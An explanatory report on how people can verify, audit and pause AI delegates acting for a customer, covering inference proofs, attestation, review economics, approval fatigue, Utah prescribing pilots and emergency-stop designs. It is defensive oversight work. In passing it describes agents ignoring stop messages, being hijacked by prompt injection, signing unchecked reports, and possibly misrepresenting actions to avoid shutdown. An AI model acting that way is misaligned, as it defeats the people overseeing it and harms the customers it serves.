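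A third party can also check which model produced an answer by running the model again with the same weights (the numbers that make up the model), prompt and random seed (which fixes the model's random choices). Even then, the answer may differ. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that rounding varies with the software and with how many requests a computer processes together, and one changed choice alters everything the model writes afterwards. Some methods, including *DiFR* (2025), are designed to handle these differences. According to Song, such methods work well when the checker has the weights, prompt and seed, but customers of a closed model don't have them. An auditor might get them under a confidentiality agreement.

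Hardware attestation replaces most of this trust in an auditor with trust in a chip manufacturer:

1. The chip sets aside a protected area of memory, loads the delegate's software there and computes a hash of it.
2. It signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software.
4. If they match, the checker releases the data or keys that the software needs.

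Hardware attestation shows which software a genuine chip loaded, provided that the chip's protection holds, but not whether the software made a good choice or received true information. The slowdown from this protection can be small. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a design that reduced it from 26 times to 1.09 times for an image-recognition model, although that model was tiny compared with a modern language model.

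The weak point is physical access. noze reports that NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protections of confidential computing on its H100 chips, but the operator or its cloud supplier keeps the machine in its own building. Attackers have also extracted secrets from Intel's SGX, an older confidential computing system, through indirect signals such as timing. Xia and colleagues find that hardware attestation is the method industry uses most, so a flaw in one family of chips could undermine many services at once.

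### Proving the computation

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a customer like Maria, who pays for one model, cannot tell whether a routing service has secretly substituted a cheaper one. In Anthropic's trading experiment, people didn't notice when a weaker model got them worse prices, so she probably wouldn't notice either.

A cryptographic proof can expose a provider that substitutes a different model. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model, a kind of sealed fingerprint of its weights. For each reply, it then proves that a model matching the commitment produced that reply from the given prompt. The checker needs the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof, but not the weights.

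It may seem surprising that anyone can check a huge calculation without repeating it. A method that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 shows how. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. The checker picks a random column of numbers, r, and tests whether:

A(Br) = Cr

For tables with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the textbook way of multiplying A by B takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this test takes about 50 million. If all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. In Sable, Solberg's system for proving language models' outputs, p is about 2.1 billion. Sable's tests are more elaborate and cover the whole model, but they also rely on random points that the provider cannot predict when it commits to its calculation.

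The cost of these proofs has fallen quickly. In November 2025 *DiFR* cited an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days, plus 23 days for commitments. That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token. Newer systems cover many tokens at once, although their timings come from different hardware and are not directly comparable:

| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size |
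|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, tested in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB |
| FlashProve, as summarised by Solberg | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | 18.8 MB |
| Sable, from Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB |

Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype for provable inference, in November 2026. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents. If Maria's delegate needed 20 model calls of that size to agree on the van, proving them all would cost $1.28 and take 31 minutes on one graphics processor, which is reasonable for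 a £950 booking. But the proofs would fill about 2.6 GiB, and checking them would take more than six minutes on one processor core.

Privacy and accuracy are bigger obstacles. Sable's proofs leak information about the weights, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the model, so Solberg recommends the system for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but its default proof checks only one token, and it cannot show that a reply wasn't cut short. Both systems also replace the usual model with a version that uses whole-number arithmetic, and the provider has to serve that version for the proof to apply to what the customer receives. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top choice of next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions.

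Checking only a random sample of the calculation takes much less work but gives a weaker guarantee. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to every intermediate value in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along a path through the model. The proof is 3.4 MB and takes about 12 milliseconds to check. Song's own sampling system works with models as companies normally run them, but at its default settings a provider could skip almost half of the committed computation on every reply and still pass. Those settings should catch a provider that swaps the whole model, but not one that cheats on a smaller scale.

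Gong, Liu and Li (2026) argue in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that even a complete proof doesn't show that the provider spent the computing power its declared model implies. A customer who pays by model size therefore needs other evidence that the declared size is real.

### Asking several checkers

Several checkers can examine the same result independently and vote, with a reward for those in the majority. Suppose three checkers read Maria's insurance policy, and each has an 80 per cent chance of judging correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with a probability of:

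0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Having three checkers vote triples the cost and roughly halves the error rate. But if all three use the same language model, they may make the same mistake, and the vote then adds almost nothing. Paying only the checkers who vote with the majority also rewards them for predicting each other's answers. If most checkers skim the policy and approve it, the one who notices that it excludes pianos doesn't get paid.

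Another approach is to accept a result unless somebody challenges it within a fixed period. If somebody does, the two sides compare their calculations at the halfway point and keep halving the disputed part until they find the first step on which they disagree, which takes about 40 rounds for a calculation with a trillion steps. A referee then repeats only that step.

Xia and colleagues cite a system of this kind that can handle a language model with 7 billion parameters on ordinary PCs. Normal operation takes little computation because nobody prepares a proof in advance, but the result isn't final until the challenge period ends, and the method fails if no honest challenger is watching. The challenger also needs the model's weights and a calculation that gives exactly the same result on every machine, and few people would do that work to protect a £90 insurance policy.

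### Checking along a chain

Maria's delegate may not deal directly with a company that does part of the work, such as the purchasing service its insurance sub-delegate hired. The sub-delegate may want to keep its supplier secret, and the two companies may use different monitoring systems.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that each delegate check the one directly below it. The purchasing service gives the sub-delegate signed evidence of the purchase. The sub-delegate checks it, signs a report and sends both to Maria's delegate, which then checks the sub-delegate's own work and whether it properly checked the purchasing service. Responsibility follows the same contracts, so if the policy is worthless, Maria's side claims against the sub-delegate's operator, which can claim against the purchasing service.

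A careless sub-delegate can defeat this arrangement by signing a report it never checked. The signature is genuine, so Maria's delegate sees nothing wrong. Longer chains are riskier. If each report has an independent 95 per cent chance of being accurate, every report in a chain of three will be accurate about 86 per cent of the time, and every report in a chain of ten about 60 per cent of the time.

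A lying sub-delegate could buy a policy for £90, report a price of £130 and keep the difference. Requiring the purchasing service's signed receipt would expose this lie, unless the same company owns the sub-delegate and the service. The insurer's signature on the policy and its price is stronger evidence, because the insurer has to honour what it signed. Maria's delegate should ask for evidence from as close to the final action as possible and occasionally contact the insurer itself. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an outside body certify a delegate's monitoring, which should reduce carelessness but cannot guarantee that any particular report is accurate.

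They also propose "liability firebreaks", points where a delegate must either accept full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the principal for new authority. Maria would then not have to investigate companies she has never heard of. Somebody must still be able to reconstruct what happened, which Bucci and Lu warn is difficult when every organisation keeps its own records. A shared task number in every receipt would at least let an investigator match them.

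### Agreeing on the evidence beforehand

Many of these problems are easier to solve before the work starts. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing a job into tasks that somebody can verify and fixing the required evidence in advance. They suggest adding a "verification_policy" field to A2A, the protocol for handing over tasks between AI systems. Their example requires a signed log of software tests and a cryptographic proof. For Maria's insurance, the field could look like this:

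```
"verification_policy": {
  "mode": "strict",
  "artifacts": [
    { "type": "insurance_policy",
      "signed_by": "insurer" },
    { "type": "cover_check",
      "item": "piano",
      "minimum_pounds": 3000,
      "validator": "independent_broker" }
  ],
  "escrow_trigger": true
}
```

The sub-delegate must deliver a policy signed by the insurer and a broker's confirmation that it covers the piano for at least £3,000. Under the last line, a third party holds the sub-delegate's fee in escrow until both arrive. A sub-delegate that cannot provide this evidence has to decline the job at the start, when Maria's delegate can still ask somebody else.

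The requirements field works only if somebody remembers to list each requirement. Strict requirements can also exclude small suppliers or raise prices, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury good. They recommend compulsory checks for sensitive work such as financial transactions, so that competitors cannot save money by skipping them.

In February 2026, critics faulted the A2A protocol for letting a delegate mark a task as completed without proof. The protocol had no standard place for a cryptographic proof, a hardware attestation or a chain of signatures. Version 1.0, released the following month, supports signatures on the Agent Card, the document in which a system describes itself and its abilities, according to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*. A signed card can prove that nobody has altered the description, but not that the system did the task. Google Cloud's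 *Package lf.a2a.v1* still lists "completed" as a final state, alongside failed, cancelled and rejected.

The criticism therefore still applies to the core protocol, though the new version makes the problem easier to fix. It has a better system for extensions, which can be made compulsory, so two companies could agree to require signed evidence with every task. But A2A is meant to connect systems from different makers that the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls "potentially opaque", and requiring proof from all of them would exclude many. When a task is reported as "completed", Maria's delegate should check that it was done before releasing any money.

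### What a correct computation leaves open

A proof can be valid even when the delegate has served Maria badly. If the operator's hidden instructions make the delegate book the £1,100 firm that pays commission over the £900 one, a proof would show that the committed model followed those instructions. If a removal firm falsely advertises that it insures pianos, the proof shows only that the model processed the false statement correctly. Song states that the system does not prove that information from outside tools is true.

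Records of the alternatives are more useful here. If the log includes every quote, Maria can see the £900 offer and ask why the delegate rejected it. The comparison still has limits, because the cheaper firm might have had poor reviews or no van big enough for the piano. The proof cannot show which of these reasons would have mattered to Maria, so somebody has to decide.

### How much to record

A complete log would help an investigator, but it would also reveal a lot about Maria's private life. It would contain her old and new addresses, her limit, a list of her valuables and the dates when her flat will be empty, which would be useful to a thief who stole the log.

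Tomašev and colleagues suggest offering several levels of monitoring. The lowest shows only whether the delegate is running. Higher levels add an outline of its plans, then its written reasoning, and finally its complete internal state. An ordinary booking needs a receipt and the quotes, but rarely the delegate's complete internal state. More detail makes sense when a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse.

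Hashes let Maria share a record without sharing its contents, but xkumakichi warns that they don't protect values that are easy to guess. If a receipt contained a plain hash of Maria's spending limit, the removal firm could hash every whole-pound amount up to £10,000 and find the match almost instantly. The random numbers used in selective disclosure prevent this if they stay secret.

The same method lets the operator destroy the quotes and their random numbers once the period for complaints has ended. The log remains intact as long as the operator keeps the hashes. If the operator destroys this data too early, nobody can show what the delegate knew when it chose the firm.

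Hashing the contents doesn't hide the pattern of activity. Anyone reading a log that lists five removal firms and three insurers in one week can tell that somebody is moving, even if every quote is unreadable. The operator could encrypt the names before an outside auditor sees the log, but it still needs to know them to run the delegate.

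## How much checking is possible and where to spend it

Receipts and logs protect Maria only if somebody reads them. Suppose her operator's delegates take a million actions a day, and a person needs six minutes to check one action against its mandate. A reviewer can check 80 actions in an eight-hour day, so checking everything would take 12,500 reviewers. Verification capacity is how much delegate activity people and their tools can check to a given standard in a given time. The operator can double its delegates by renting more computers, but it would then have to find and train another 12,500 reviewers to keep checking everything.

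### Cheap work and expensive checks

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model on this imbalance. They rank tasks by how hard they are to automate, from i = 0 to i = 1, and give each task two costs:

cost to automate = i/K

cost to verify = w × t/E

K stands for computing power combined with the knowledge AI systems can draw on, so the cost to automate falls as computers improve. The cost to verify depends on the human checker's wage, w, and experience, E, and on the feedback latency, t, which is the time it takes to find out whether a result was right. This delay is short for a wrong date on Maria's receipt and long for a gap in her insurance. The model includes it as a cost because whoever approved the policy remains responsible for it in the meantime.

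Experienced checkers can foresee problems, but they charge more. If pay rises with experience to the power of 1.5, for example, a checker with twice the experience costs about 41 per cent more per check.

In the model, companies use AI for a task when automating it costs less than the human wage. They can afford to check the result when the cost is below the verification budget, which is the most anyone will pay for the check. These two tests sort tasks into four zones, shown here with examples from a removal:

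| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: booking a van at an agreed price | Runaway risk zone: choosing an insurance policy that nobody tests until there is a claim |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: carrying a piano downstairs | Pure tacit zone: deciding which of two sisters should keep the piano |

The "verifiable share" is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply and people can afford to check. The "measurability gap" is the share that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. The gap can understate the risk. Suppose AI can cheaply do 70 tasks out of 100 and people can afford to check 50, but only 40 tasks meet both conditions. The gap is 20 tasks, but 30 can go ahead unchecked. Catalini and colleagues recognise that the risk comes from these 30.

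They expect the gap to widen, partly because AI is taking over the routine work that helps juniors become experts. They cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI.

Unchecked work goes ahead because skipping the check saves the operator money. Suppose a £5 check would prevent a 1 per cent chance of a £1,000 loss. The check prevents an average loss of £10, so it is worth doing. But if the operator's terms of service cap its liability at £100, skipping the check saves it £5 and costs it only £1 on average, while the customer bears the rest of the loss. Without the cap, the operator would be willing to pay up to £10 for the check. Catalini and colleagues therefore want the law to make companies bear more of the losses they cause.

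They also suggest limiting how much work AI does according to how much of it people can check. In their model, the amount of harmful output is:

(1 − a)(1 − v)L

The formula L(1 − v)(1 − a) estimates the number of harmful actions, where L is the amount of work AI does, v is the share of it that people can verify, and a measures how well the AI's behaviour matches what people intended, from 0 to 1. With a million actions a day, v = 0.6 and a = 0.95, the estimate is 20,000 harmful actions a day. A regulator willing to tolerate only 10,000 could make the operator halve its activity or raise the verified share to 80 per cent. Because a is very hard to measure for a real delegate, the formula is more useful for comparing policies than for setting a legal limit.

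### What happens when people approve each action

One way to keep people in control is to ask them before every action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, does this by default when it wants to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention, which it calls "approval fatigue".

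Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, an article in a security newsletter, puts the approval rate for such requests at 93 per cent. That rate alone doesn't show that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93 per cent if that share of the requests were harmless. A better test would plant harmful requests among the ordinary ones and count how many of the planted ones people approve.

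Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that, with experience, users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

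That is plausible, but interruptions are a rough measure of oversight. People gave missing context or corrections in 32 per cent of interruptions, and Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

Difficult work gets less human attention than easy work. Anthropic also studied nearly a million tool calls (single uses of an outside tool) by systems its customers had built. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. Overall, 73 per cent of calls appeared to involve a person, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and it could not tell whether a person had read a particular request. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, so the figures could be very different for delegates that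 shop or file forms.

A delegate can save human attention by asking questions at the right moments. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Tomašev and colleagues want delegates to ask for clarification whenever an instruction is permitted but ambiguous, such as Maria's request for "the cheapest cover". But a delegate can't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments.

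Two careful approvals would probably help Maria more than twenty quick ones. She could approve the mandate at the start and the final order before it becomes binding, and leave the haggling to her delegate.

### AI checkers and their blind spots

Catalini and colleagues regard human time as the ultimate limit on checking. This is partly true by definition, because they count a check as machine work once a machine can measure whether the result is right, as when software tests new code. How much checking is left for people varies by task. Software can check most of Maria's move, but only she can say whether she would pay £50 more for a firm that has moved pianos before.

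AI checkers become cheaper as computing power grows, so companies have good reason to use them in place of people. Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker built like the delegate may share its blind spots. In their model, a penalty for these shared blind spots makes AI behaviour drift from human intentions much faster. They assume the penalty is large and do not measure it.

To see why the overlap matters, suppose delegates make 1,000 mistakes and an AI checker catches 90 per cent of those it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, 100 get through. If it shares the delegates' blind spot for 400 of them, it catches 540 of the other 600, and 460 get through. Running the checker again may catch a few more, but at least 400 will still get through.

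The evidence suggests that the accuracy of AI checkers depends heavily on the task. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments missed only one cheat, but the cheats were all attempts to satisfy a faulty test. Anthropic's Claude Code has an auto mode that reviews actions so that users don't have to approve each one. Software developer Simon Willison points out that it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11 per cent of cases. But he prefers it to asking people for constant approval, and worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage.

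Even an imperfect AI checker can help human reviewers find far more mistakes. Suppose 20,000 of the million daily actions (2 per cent) contain a mistake, and the AI checker flags 90 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good actions. People then have 27,800 cases to examine, which takes about 348 reviewers at 80 checks each. If they recognise 80 per cent of the real mistakes, they find 14,400. The same reviewers picking actions at random would find about 445. The limit of 80 checks per person therefore still constrains review, but much less than it first appears to, as long as somebody also looks for the 2,000 mistakes that the AI checker missed.

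### How many checks deter cheating

Discouraging dishonesty takes far fewer checks than catching every mistake. The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in 1968. Suppose cheating earns g. A cheat who gets caught loses that gain and also pays a penalty, S. If the chance of detection is p, the average profit from cheating is:

(1 − p)g − pS

Cheating stops being profitable when:

p ≥ g/(g + S)

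Suppose an operator can earn a hidden £50 commission by steering a customer to a more expensive firm, and the penalty is £450. To remove the expected profit from cheating, the chance of detection must be at least 50/500, or 10 per cent. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the cheating they examine, they need to review 10/0.8 = 12.5 per cent of actions. For a million actions a day at six minutes each, that takes about 1,560 reviewers. Raising the penalty to £4,950 lowers the required chance of detection to 1 per cent, the review rate to 1.25 per cent, and the number of reviewers to about 156.

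Someone other than the operator has to choose which actions to review, or the operator can keep its own dishonest bookings from being reviewed. The penalty must also fall on the operator, not on the delegate.

The formula treats every booking as a separate gamble, but an operator that favours its partners usually does so through an instruction that affects thousands of bookings. If 1 per cent of its bookings were dishonest, 300 random reviews would have a 91 per cent chance of catching at least one, which could lead an investigator to the instruction behind the rest. A few hundred reviews might therefore deter a large operator if the penalty covers every affected booking.

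Honest mistakes are different because nobody chooses them. A delegate that reads "fourth floor" as "ground floor" gains nothing, so a penalty has no profit to cancel out. Fines may persuade the operator to test its delegates more carefully, but they don't help the customer whose booking has already gone wrong. If delegates make 20,000 mistakes a day, reviewing 12.5 per cent of actions finds 2,000 of them, while reviewing 1.25 per cent finds 200. Raising the penalty in order to review less takes about 1,400 fewer reviewers but leaves another 1,800 mistakes uncorrected every day.

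Penalties can't rise without limit either. Reviewers sometimes condemn honest work, and if they do so in 2 per cent of 12,500 daily reviews, they will wrongly impose about 250 penalties of £4,950 each day. English courts also refuse to enforce a penalty in a contract if it is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. And a company can't pay more than it has, so an operator with £1 million has little more to fear from a £50 million penalty than from a £1 million one.

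A bond deals with this last problem. The operator puts money at risk in advance, and loses it if an investigator finds that the operator broke a rule. The bond has to cover all the penalties that could build up before the first case is decided. If the operator cheats on 10,000 bookings a day and reviewers catch 1 per cent of them, it owes 100 penalties of £4,950, or £495,000 a day. If cases take 30 days to decide, the bond should be about £15 million.

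Few start-ups could tie up that much money. An insurer could guarantee the bond for a fee and would have its own reason to inspect the operator. Catalini and colleagues expect a market like this to develop, but fear that a few large underwriters would employ most of the best checkers.

### Where to spend scarce checks

Tomašev and colleagues think the amount of oversight should depend on how serious a failure would be, how easily someone could undo it, how uncertain the situation is and how hard the result is to verify. The first three affect what a check is worth:

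value of a check = chance of a mistake × loss the check can prevent × chance the check finds the mistake

Suppose a reviewer costs £20 an hour, so a six-minute check costs £2, and finds 80 per cent of mistakes. With invented but reasonable figures, Maria's operator might reach these decisions:

| Action | Chance of a mistake | Preventable loss | Value of a check | Worth £2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
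| Ask a firm for a quote | 5% | £1 | £0.04 | No |
| Book a van with free cancellation | 2% | £50 | £0.80 | No |
| Book the same van with no refund | 2% | £950 | £15.20 | Yes |
| Insure a £3,000 piano | 10% | £30 | £2.40 | Just |

The preventable loss on the piano is only £30 because the table assumes a 1 per cent chance that the movers damage it. The two van bookings differ only in whether Maria can cancel, and that difference changes the decision.

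If 0.8 per cent of a million actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, 100 reviewers could check all 8,000. Delegates that pay deposits and sign contracts probably take irreversible actions more often than programming tools do, so the number to check would be higher.

New situations deserve extra checks because any estimate of the chance of a mistake is little more than a guess. When a delegate insures its first piano or starts using a new model, the result of each check also helps people decide how closely to check later cases.

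Some checks should still be random. If the operator knows that reviewers read only bookings above £500, it can cheat on bookings of £499 without being caught. Random checks can also find mistakes that an AI checker doesn't flag, and they give a fair estimate of the overall error rate. If 300 perfectly accurate random reviews find no mistakes, the operator can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent, whether its delegates took ten thousand actions or ten million. If reviews catch only 80 per cent of mistakes, the limit rises to 1.25 per cent.

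### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing a system that starts with many checks and reduces them as evidence accumulates. In a one-year pilot that ends on 5 October 2027, AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
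2. Up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a sample every week.

Light checking makes sense for this task. The AI can choose only from approved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne, so most mistakes should be mild and easy to reverse.

The early stages give only limited evidence of how often the AI makes mistakes. If doctors found no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be about 3 per cent. After 500 cases without a mistake, it could still be 0.6 per cent. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the AI's recommendations in real cases, but agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy because two good doctors may choose different creams for the same patient.

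In another Utah pilot, an AI from the company Legion renews psychiatric medication and must pass two stages of review. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with the AI in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 cases, which they review in advance, and in more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Monthly checks of random samples follow. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97 per cent would have about a 13 per cent chance of passing the first stage, but almost no chance of passing the second. Legion's AI must also hand a case to a clinician immediately if it detects a danger such as suicidal thoughts, or if the patient asks for a person.

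Critics object to the reduction in checks. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of an earlier pilot, in which AI from the company Doctronic renews nearly 200 common medications. The board complained that nobody had consulted it, and argued that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. This objection is stronger for long-term medication than for acne cream. A doctor may correctly agree with a renewal today and still miss a problem that develops slowly.

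Another weakness is that some checks aren't independent. A company's own doctors may be honest, but the company benefits when they agree with its AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with doctors in its first five months, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own doctors supplied the data. Utah has since started an independent review. Nolla's chief medical adviser is also one of the doctors overseeing its pilot.

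Staged checking also depends on the same AI being used from the first stage to the last. An operator who replaces the model should go back at least one stage, because the earlier cases provide little evidence about the new model's mistakes.

### Who pays for the checks

Low prices leave little room for human review. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, reports that Doctronic charges $4 per prescription renewal. A doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10 per cent of those after that. Suppose a review takes three minutes and costs $7.50. Reviewing every renewal would cost almost twice the fee, while reviewing 10 per cent would add an average of 75 cents per renewal.

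The same arithmetic puts poorer customers at a disadvantage. A £2 check adds 0.2 per cent to Maria's £950 booking but 20 per cent to a £10 grocery order. Measuring losses in pounds makes this worse, because a check on a large purchase protects more money. But losing £200 could leave someone with £250 in the bank unable to pay the rent. An operator could ask customers how large a loss they could bear, and check more carefully when a purchase comes close to that amount.

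Compulsory review of every case could harm the people it is meant to protect. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A doctor's fee for every prescription could price out some customers who might have no other way to get treatment.

Liability rules can protect customers whatever they pay. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. This gives Nolla a reason to check its cheapest cases too, though an injured patient still needs the time and money to make a claim.

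Random checks can also protect everyone at low cost, because an operator that doesn't know which bookings a reviewer will examine has to handle them all honestly. Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat checking infrastructure as a public good. If each check costs £2, a levy of 2.5p per action would pay for an outside auditor to review 1.25 per cent of actions. That is enough to deter an operator from cheating to gain £50 if the penalty is £4,950.

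This protection fails if customers on cheaper plans get fewer checks. Suppose the penalty is £450 and reviewers examine 12.5 per cent of bookings on the expensive plan but only 2 per cent on the cheap one. The chance of detection on the cheap plan is 1.6 per cent, so the operator makes an average of £42 each time it cheats one of those customers. Requiring the same minimum rate of random checks on every plan would remove this temptation. Wealthier customers could still pay for extra reviews, which would be more likely to catch their delegates' honest mistakes in time.

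## How a delegate can be paused and who may do it

A reviewer who finds a delegate making bad bookings needs a way to stop it before it makes more. A pause temporarily removes a delegate's power to act. Revocation permanently cancels a mandate or credential, so Maria would have to sign a new one before her delegate could act again. A pause suits a problem that nobody has explained yet. If a thief has copied the delegate's key, Maria needs revocation, because the thief will still have the key when a pause ends.

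Suppose Maria checks her phone on the evening of 8 December and finds that her delegate has paid one of the removal firms a £60 "priority fee" she doesn't recognise. She presses "pause". The van is already booked, but the sub-delegate is still looking for insurance.

### From the alarm to the restart

Maria triggered this pause herself, but software can do it too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends monitoring that raises an alert or pauses a delegate when its behaviour looks unusual. Such monitoring will sometimes stop a delegate that has done nothing wrong. Let p be the chance that something is wrong, L the loss a pause would prevent, and C the cost of an unnecessary interruption. Pausing is worthwhile if:

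pL > (1 − p)C

which simplifies to:

p > C/(L + C)

If an interruption costs £100 and a faulty delegate could lose £4,000 before anyone looked, a 2.5 per cent chance of a fault is enough to justify a pause. If the delegate is only comparing quotes and could lose £5, the monitor should be about 95 per cent sure there is a fault before pausing it.

Whoever receives the pause order then has to check who sent it, because a rival or an angry ex-partner could forge one. Maria's phone signs the order with the key that signed her mandate, but she may be calling from a friend's phone because hers was stolen. Banks will block a card after a few questions but ask for much stronger proof before they send a new one. Pausing a delegate should likewise require less proof than restarting it, since a false pause usually wastes a few hours and a false restart could lose the whole budget.

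The next step is to freeze the delegate's credentials. Maria's cancellation address shows the mandate as paused, and the payment company refuses any request that relies on it. The operator stops issuing access tokens, disables the delegate's key, and logs it out of any website it was using through Maria's own account. Blocking payments should come first, because that prevents most of the expensive mistakes even if the rest takes longer. The freeze can still fail at a service that relies on the result of an earlier check, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call a stale "allow" decision.

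The pause also has to reach every system down the delegation chain. The operator can warn only the systems it knows about, so the agencies want a recorded chain of grants and an expiry time on every grant that a delegate passes on. If each system in a chain of three checks with the one above it every five minutes to see whether the mandate still stands, the pause may take 15 minutes to reach the last one. If all three check Maria's cancellation address directly, it reaches each of them within five minutes. The removal firms also need notice, because the delegate's apparent authority may otherwise continue.

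The pause leaves the van booking in place, because Maria's delegate had authority when it signed. If the balance falls due while the delegate is frozen, the operator should show Maria what she owes and let her pay it herself. Freezing everything can also do harm, since the piano may travel uninsured if the insurance task stops for two weeks. A better design would let the sub-delegate keep collecting quotes but take away its power to buy.

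Before lifting the pause, somebody should find out what caused it. Suppose the fee came from hidden text on a firm's website. The operator improves its filter, issues new keys and restarts the delegate with a lower spending limit. Offers may have expired during the pause, so the delegate should ask for fresh quotes before it signs anything. Maria's mandate still lapses on 14 December. She chose that date to protect herself, so a pause shouldn't extend the mandate without her signature.

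### Why the stop can't rely on the model

The simplest way to stop a delegate is to tell it to stop, but it may not comply. The researcher whose delegate deleted her emails in February 2026 told it to stop in several messages, but it carried on until she reached the computer it was running on. A delegate controlled by a prompt injection has an attacker's instructions to follow as well as Maria's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that an AI system may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down.

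Telling a delegate to stop isn't enough, even if the model obeys perfectly. It may have started sub-delegates that never see Maria's message, and it can't stop a thief who is using its key from another computer. Freezing credentials works in all of these cases. The delegate can still write "I accept" to the removal firm, but the firm's check of the mandate fails and the payment company refuses to pay.

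Messaging the model to pause is still useful because a cooperative delegate can then leave its work in order, for example by telling the firm that it will be away until tomorrow. But some harmful actions need no mandate, such as sending Maria's new address to a stranger. To prevent those, the operator also has to cut the delegate's network access or shut down the computer it runs on.

### A proposed emergency stop

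No common protocol yet offers a standard way to pause any delegate. Howlett (2026), in *The Covenant*, an Internet draft, proposes one with three levels:

| Level | What happens | Who can restart it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend | The delegate makes no outgoing calls, queues incoming requests and keeps its place in the task | Whoever ordered the stop, or a higher authority |
| Terminate | The session ends, and the system voids unsettled payments | The operator |
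| Halt | Everything stops at once, with no orderly shutdown, and nobody can start new copies | Whoever ordered the stop, or a higher authority |

Each pause order carries a level, a scope, a reason, a time and a signature. Authority is hierarchical, and nobody can stop a delegate outside their own part of the hierarchy. A company can stop one of its delegates or all of them, a family can suspend only the children's AI, and a regulator can halt every delegate registered in its territory. AI systems can see the results of an order but cannot access the part of the system that issues it.

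A delegate can be stopped without its cooperation. Every delegate carries a signed badge, which participating services check against a public registry before they accept a connection. If the delegate ignores an order to stop, its governing authority revokes the badge. Services then close its connections, and unsettled payments freeze.

This would work well if most payment companies and online services checked badges, but it would have little effect if few did. Howlett makes participation voluntary and expects services to join because outsiders would lose access to the market, but that is a weak incentive while the market has no members. The example order in the draft has an empty expiry field, so a stop could last indefinitely. The draft is one person's proposal and expires on 10 December 2026 unless Howlett renews it.

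### What a delegate can commit before the stop works

Until services refuse its credentials, a delegate can keep making commitments. The most it can commit in that time is:

commitments per minute × value of each × minutes until the credentials stop working

Suppose a company's purchasing delegate makes 20 commitments a minute at £40 each. If its access token lives for 60 minutes after the stop order, the delegate can commit:

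20 × £40 × 60 = £48,000

If the token lives for five minutes, the figure is:

20 × £40 × 5 = £4,000

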